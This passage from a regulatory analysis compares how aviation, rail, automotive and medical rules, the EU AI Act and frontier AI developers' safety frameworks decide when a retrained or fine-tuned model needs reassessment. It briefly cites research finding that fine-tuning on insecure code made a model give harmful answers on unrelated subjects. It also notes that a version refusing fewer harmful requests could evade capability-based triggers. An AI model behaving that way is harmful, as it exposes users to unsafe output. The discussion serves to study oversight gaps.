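| Development environment | A newer version of the learning framework | Operating conditions and data quality requirements stay the same |
| Computer that runs the model | New hardware or software on board | Revise the architecture and the requirements that follow from it |

In all four cases, the developer has to return to the component's requirements and verify each one.

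This part of the paper opens with a note that modification of previously developed models "is not warranted". EASA probably means that the four cases assume an unmodified model, not that modification is banned, because the same chapter starts by expecting applicants to consider modifying models once the first ones are in service. The snow update fits none of the four cases, since its purpose is to change the weights. Transfer learning is the closest match, so an applicant should expect to meet the learning objectives again in full.

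If the old images and their labels haven't changed, the developer can presumably present the old checks of them as evidence instead of repeating them. But most of the work saved is on the data and the surrounding software, and very little is on tests of the network's answers. This is consistent with the experiments on newly broken cases, but a developer who faces nearly the full programme for each update has a reason to save up corrections, and the faulty version stays in service in the meantime.

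### The proposal of November 2025

EASA began to turn this guidance into rules on 10 November 2025, when it published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. EASA describes the proposal as detailed specifications on trustworthy AI that respond to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The public had three months to comment (AINonline, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, 2025). The proposal covers AI that assists people and AI that works in a team with them.

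Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports EASA's position that models may not learn during operation in certified environments. Developers train them offline and introduce each update through a controlled, documented change process. Performance is monitored in service for deviations, and organisations must define measurable indicators for this and keep traceable records.

These conditions specify how an update may reach the aircraft, but not how much of the old evidence remains valid. A change process that is "controlled and documented" could involve repeating every test or only a few. The concept paper is the better guide on this question, since EASA based its rulemaking on it.

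The missing part may come from a second proposal, which will connect the general framework with the existing aviation regulations. The news site Unmanned Airspace reported that EASA planned it for 2026, but EASA (2026), a paper for a conference in September of that year, did not include it in a list of the agency's recent work on AI. According to the terms of reference in EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the regulations that EASA intends to amend include the one on initial airworthiness. That regulation contains the rules on major and minor changes, so an amendment could settle whether new weights are a major or a minor change. At present, an applicant could try to argue that weights are parameters, but would have to show that they vary within a range already verified, which would take something like the interval proofs described earlier.

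EASA has written a third issue of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), symbolic AI and systems that act without a person's supervision. This text is also a draft, and comments on it closed on 12 August 2026 (EASA, 2026). According to Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, the programme belongs to a phase that runs from 2024 to 2027.

Certification projects have begun before the rules are in place. An authority can write a special condition, a requirement for one product or type of product that the normal rules don't cover. UK CAA's *Trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* is one, prompted by proposals to EASA to embed a neural network trained by deep learning. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reported that EASA's AI programme manager expected an AI system for detecting other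 aircraft might be certified early in 2026, with continuous safety assessment in service. A developer who retrains such a system would have to check it against the conditions of its approval.

### The industry standard and the FAA

SAE International and EUROCAE are jointly writing a standard, ARP6983/ED-324, that is meant to supply the engineering detail. EASA plans to draw on this standard, research and certification projects to complete its own list of acceptable methods. The standard was still a draft in 2025. Until an authority formally recognises it, a developer who follows it will have a well-organised argument but no guarantee that the authority will accept that argument.

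The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance distinguishes "learned" AI, which is trained and then frozen, from "learning" AI, which goes on changing in operation. Each time a frozen network is retrained, the result is therefore a new version that must be assured before release. The FAA wants to begin with lower-risk uses, work within existing aviation rules where it can, and rely on industry standards. The roadmap sets a general direction and has no counterpart to EASA's numbered objectives, so an American applicant has to agree with the FAA, project by project, on what must be done again after retraining.

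Europe and the United States therefore agree that weights must be frozen in service, at least at first.

### Railways: "not recommended"

CENELEC deals with machine learning in one row of table A.3 of EN 50716, which rates techniques for the architecture of railway software.

| Integrity level | Rating of AI and machine learning | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Basic Integrity | – | No recommendation for or against |
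| SIL 1, 2, 3 and 4 | NR | Positively not recommended |

"Not recommended" is weaker than a ban. A supplier may use the technique if it records its reasons in the software quality assurance plan, but it then gives up the protection of using a combination of techniques that CENELEC has approved. The assessor must accept an approved combination and may check only whether the supplier applied the techniques correctly. The supplier must justify any other combination, and the assessor may disagree.

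The same table recommends a safety bag, an independent monitor of the kind described in the previous section, at all four SILs. A supplier could instead put an obstacle-detecting network at Basic Integrity and give the safety function to a conventional monitor at SIL 2. Retraining the network would then fall under the ordinary rules for changing Basic Integrity software. But the supplier would have to prove that the train stays safe whatever the network does, which is difficult if the monitor cannot detect some of the obstacles.

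A 2026 draft amendment does not change the ratings. CENELEC says the changes are broadly editorial because standards for verifying machine learning in railways are at an early stage. The amendment will state that table A.3 is mainly about the architecture of safety-related functions and does not strictly apply to support tools, and it will give examples of machine learning in areas that are not safety-critical. This would give some clarity to a supplier who wants to generate test cases with a neural network, but a supplier who wants to retrain a network that helps to drive the train would still have no procedure to follow.

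### Road vehicles

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends the functional-safety approach of ISO 26262 to AI in cars. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that ISO can issue before there is enough agreement for a full standard. Suppliers must follow ISO/PAS 8800 only if a contract requires it.

The specification gives datasets a life cycle of their own, from requirements through design and verification to maintenance. When engineers add pictures of a new kind of road sign, they must therefore check whether the dataset still meets its requirements, and whether those requirements were complete, before they look at the network's new score. The specification also covers safety during operation, so what a carmaker learns from cars on the road can lead to a new version. The developer must then renew the argument that the AI system is safe. As in ISO 26262, the company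 does this work itself. The specification sets no limit on the number of newly broken cases.

For type approval, a new set of weights is a software update, so UN Regulation 156 applies. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, ties the software to its approval with the same sort of identification number. The manufacturer has to decide whether the retrained system still matches what the authority approved. This is easy if the new weights are for a different maximum speed. But if the declared functions are the same and the system now brakes later for one motorcyclist in a thousand, only tests would reveal the change. The UN's vehicle forum has also been working on a broader regulation for automated driving systems, based on an audited safety management system, a safety case and reports from service. Under such rules, a retrained system would need an updated safety case, which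 incidents on the road could call into question.

### Medical devices: approving the change first

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has gone furthest in letting developers retrain a model without seeking approval each time. Normally, the manufacturer of an approved device has to make a new submission if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In December 2022, Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which allows the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. Changes that follow the plan need no new submission.

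The FDA's guidance for AI-enabled devices, which it finalised in December 2024, divides the plan into three parts.

- Description of modifications: the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make, such as retraining on images from other brands of scanner, and whether they will apply to all devices or only some.
- Modification protocol: how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test against acceptance criteria fixed in advance, and deliver the update to users.
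- Impact assessment: the benefits and risks of each change, how the protocol controls the risks, and what happens when several changes are combined.

The last part is a change impact analysis that the manufacturer writes before making the change. The manufacturer can't know which answers will be wrong with the new weights, so it describes the kind of change and specifies the test that every version must pass.

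Suppose, with invented figures, that a program detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Its plan allows retraining on images from new scanners if the network structure and purpose stay the same. Each new version must find at least 890 of 1,000 collapsed lungs in a hidden test set. The approved version finds 900 and a retrained one finds 910, so the manufacturer may release it. But the new version may find 40 cases that the approved one missed and miss 30 that it found. If 25 of those 30 patients were X-rayed on portable machines in intensive care, the manufacturer can release a version that is worse for the sickest patients. A better plan would set a separate minimum for portable machines or limit the number of newly missed cases, and the FDA can ask for this before it approves the plan.

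An early example is Caption Guidance, which helps medical staff capture usable ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020, before the new law, with a plan for future changes. The FDA's rule for this type of device requires a protocol that describes how far the device may change before the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The protocol must also contain the measures, acceptance criteria and analysis methods for testing changes within its scope. The approved documents therefore define which changes need review, whereas in aviation each change is classified once it arises.

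The plan can't change what the device is for, so the X-ray program could not start looking for tumours. The FDA expects a limited number of specific modifications that the manufacturer can verify and validate, not a general promise to improve the model. A manufacturer that departs from the protocol, for example by accepting a version that found 885 collapsed lungs, loses the exemption for that change. Changing the plan itself usually requires a new submission. A competitor that wants to show its device is as safe as one already on the market has to compare it with the version before any changes under the plan, which prevents a series of small updates from gradually lowering the standard.

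The FDA also allows plans under which devices update automatically or adapt differently at different hospitals, while EASA rules out learning in operation. The rules differ partly because a doctor can often look at an X-ray again, while a flight crew may have only a few seconds to respond.

### The EU AI Act

Article 43(4) of the AI Act has a similar mechanism for high-risk AI systems in the EU. A system that has been through a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements, needs a new one after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation don't count as substantial.

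The AI Act's wording is close to that of the American plan, but the FDA reviews the plan and can refuse it. Under the Act, providers of many high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications, carry out the conformity assessment themselves, so they alone decide whether their list of planned changes is specific enough. The Act also has no equivalent of the detailed modification protocol. A provider might write "periodic retraining on recent data" and consider every future version covered. It is unsettled whether a market authority would agree, because the duties for high-risk systems have not yet started to apply.

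Article 43(4) does not directly govern aircraft, trains or cars, which have their own sector laws. Instead, the EU is to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new rules for those sectors. That is why the EASA proposal refers to those requirements, which form Section 2 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 43 is in Section 5, so EASA is free to design its own rule on modifications.

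### When a modifier of a general-purpose model becomes its provider

The AI Act sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose models, such as large language models. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies another company's model, for example by fine-tuning it, becomes the provider of the modified model if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's practical test is whether the modification took more than one third of the computation used to train the original.

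If the company can't find out the original figure, it uses a third of the Act's own threshold instead. That threshold is 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and 10²³ for others. Outside the systemic-risk rules, the new provider's duties cover only the modification, so it has to document its own training data and changes but not the original model's.

The test is easy to apply. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word). Suppose a company fine-tunes a model with 70 billion weights on three million tokens:

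6 × 70 billion × 3 million ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁸ operations.

If the original training took 3 × 10²⁴, the limit is 10²⁴, and the company is below it by a factor of about 800,000. The Commission expected few modifications to reach the limit at present.

Fine-tuning on insecure code, which Betley and colleagues found could produce harmful answers on unrelated subjects, is a job of about this size, so it falls far below the computation limit. That would be a serious fault in a safety test, but the Commission uses the limit to divide legal duties between companies. If every fine-tuning run made a small firm a provider, thousands of firms would have to produce documentation, much of it about trivial changes. The drawback is that nobody may have a duty under these rules to evaluate what the fine-tuning did, because the original provider did not make the change and the modifier falls below the limit. A firm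 that uses the modified model in a high-risk system still has the duties for that system.

### When developers reassess their own models

Developers of the most capable models have published policies on when they will retest for dangerous capabilities, such as help with making biological weapons. Early versions relied on effective compute, the computation used in training adjusted for improvements in method. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework (2023) called for evaluations at every doubling of effective compute. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework (2024) aimed for an evaluation at every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

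Anthropic's 2025 policy called for a comprehensive assessment if a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed, defined as a fourfold increase in effective compute, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Anthropic said it counted calendar time because it had no better measure of what those improvements added. It has since replaced this version of the policy.

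OpenAI's 2025 framework relied on the effects of a change instead. It covered any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold whose risks an existing safeguards report did not address. OpenAI's examples included a significant change in the conditions of use, such as releasing the weights or letting customers fine-tune the model, and incremental updates with unexpectedly large gains in capability. The first example resembles the avionics rule that moving unchanged software to another aircraft counts as a change. The second is hard to apply because someone has to test an update to discover that its gains are unexpectedly large. To find such gains, a company can run a few quick tests on every version and a full assessment when those tests show a jump.

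All these triggers depend on new capabilities. A version that is no more capable but refuses fewer harmful requests might not set them off, although it could be more dangerous in use.

These are company policies, which the companies can rewrite. California's frontier AI law of 2025 gives them some legal force, because it requires the largest developers to publish such a framework and follow it. The law also requires a report when a developer releases a substantially modified version of a frontier model.

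### Which texts bind

| Text | Status | What sets off new work |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Guidance | Reuse, further training, or a new setting, tool or computer |
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Draft | Every model update |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Industry standard, a draft in 2025 | – |
| FAA roadmap | Statement of policy | Every new version of a frozen model |
| EN 50716, table A.3 | Standard, which suppliers follow to show compliance | Any change; machine learning not recommended from SIL 1 |
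| EN 50716, 2026 amendment | Draft | No new trigger |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Specification, binding by contract | Changed data, or findings from the road |
| UN Regulation 156 | Binding where countries apply it | An update that affects the type approval |
| Section 515C (United States) | Law | A change outside the approved plan |
| FDA guidance on plans | Guidance | – |
| AI Act, Article 43(4) | Law, not yet applicable to high-risk systems | A substantial modification |
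| Commission guidelines on general-purpose models | Guidance | More than a third of the original computation |
| Developers' frameworks | Company policy | Capability gains, computation or elapsed time |

### Effect, computation or a range approved in advance

Most of the older rules base the trigger on a change's effect, which is what matters for safety. This worked reasonably well for conventional software because engineers could predict much of the effect from the design. For a retrained network, they learn the effect mainly by testing, so they have to do much of the work before they know whether the rule requires it. A developer with a deadline can also optimistically describe an update as a refinement, and a reviewer who sees only the description has no trace links to challenge it with.

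Computation avoids both problems, because the developer knows it before training and an outsider can check it from the records. But it measures only the amount of training, and the experiments described earlier show that very little training can have broad effects. Lowering the limit would not solve this, because a limit low enough to catch training on three million tokens would also catch nearly every harmless fine-tuning run.

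When a regulator approves a range of changes in advance, the developer argues for that range before it has a finished version to defend. Unlike the other two triggers, this approach also makes the acceptance test part of the approval. For the snow update, an aviation version of the FDA's plan might allow further training on images from new weather conditions, provided that the network and hidden test set stay the same, no critical case that passed before now fails, and the developer makes only a fixed number of attempts on the test set. EASA's exception for parameters is similar but narrower, and it relies on values that engineers have already tested rather than on future tests.

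The authority would therefore have to rely on the tests to assess weights that nobody has seen, which is harder to justify at Level B than for a device whose output a doctor reviews. The plan also covers only what the developer foresaw. If the plan mentioned only weather and pilots reported that the estimator confused a newly painted taxiway with the runway, the correction would have to go through the ordinary procedure, probably while aircraft were still flying with the fault.
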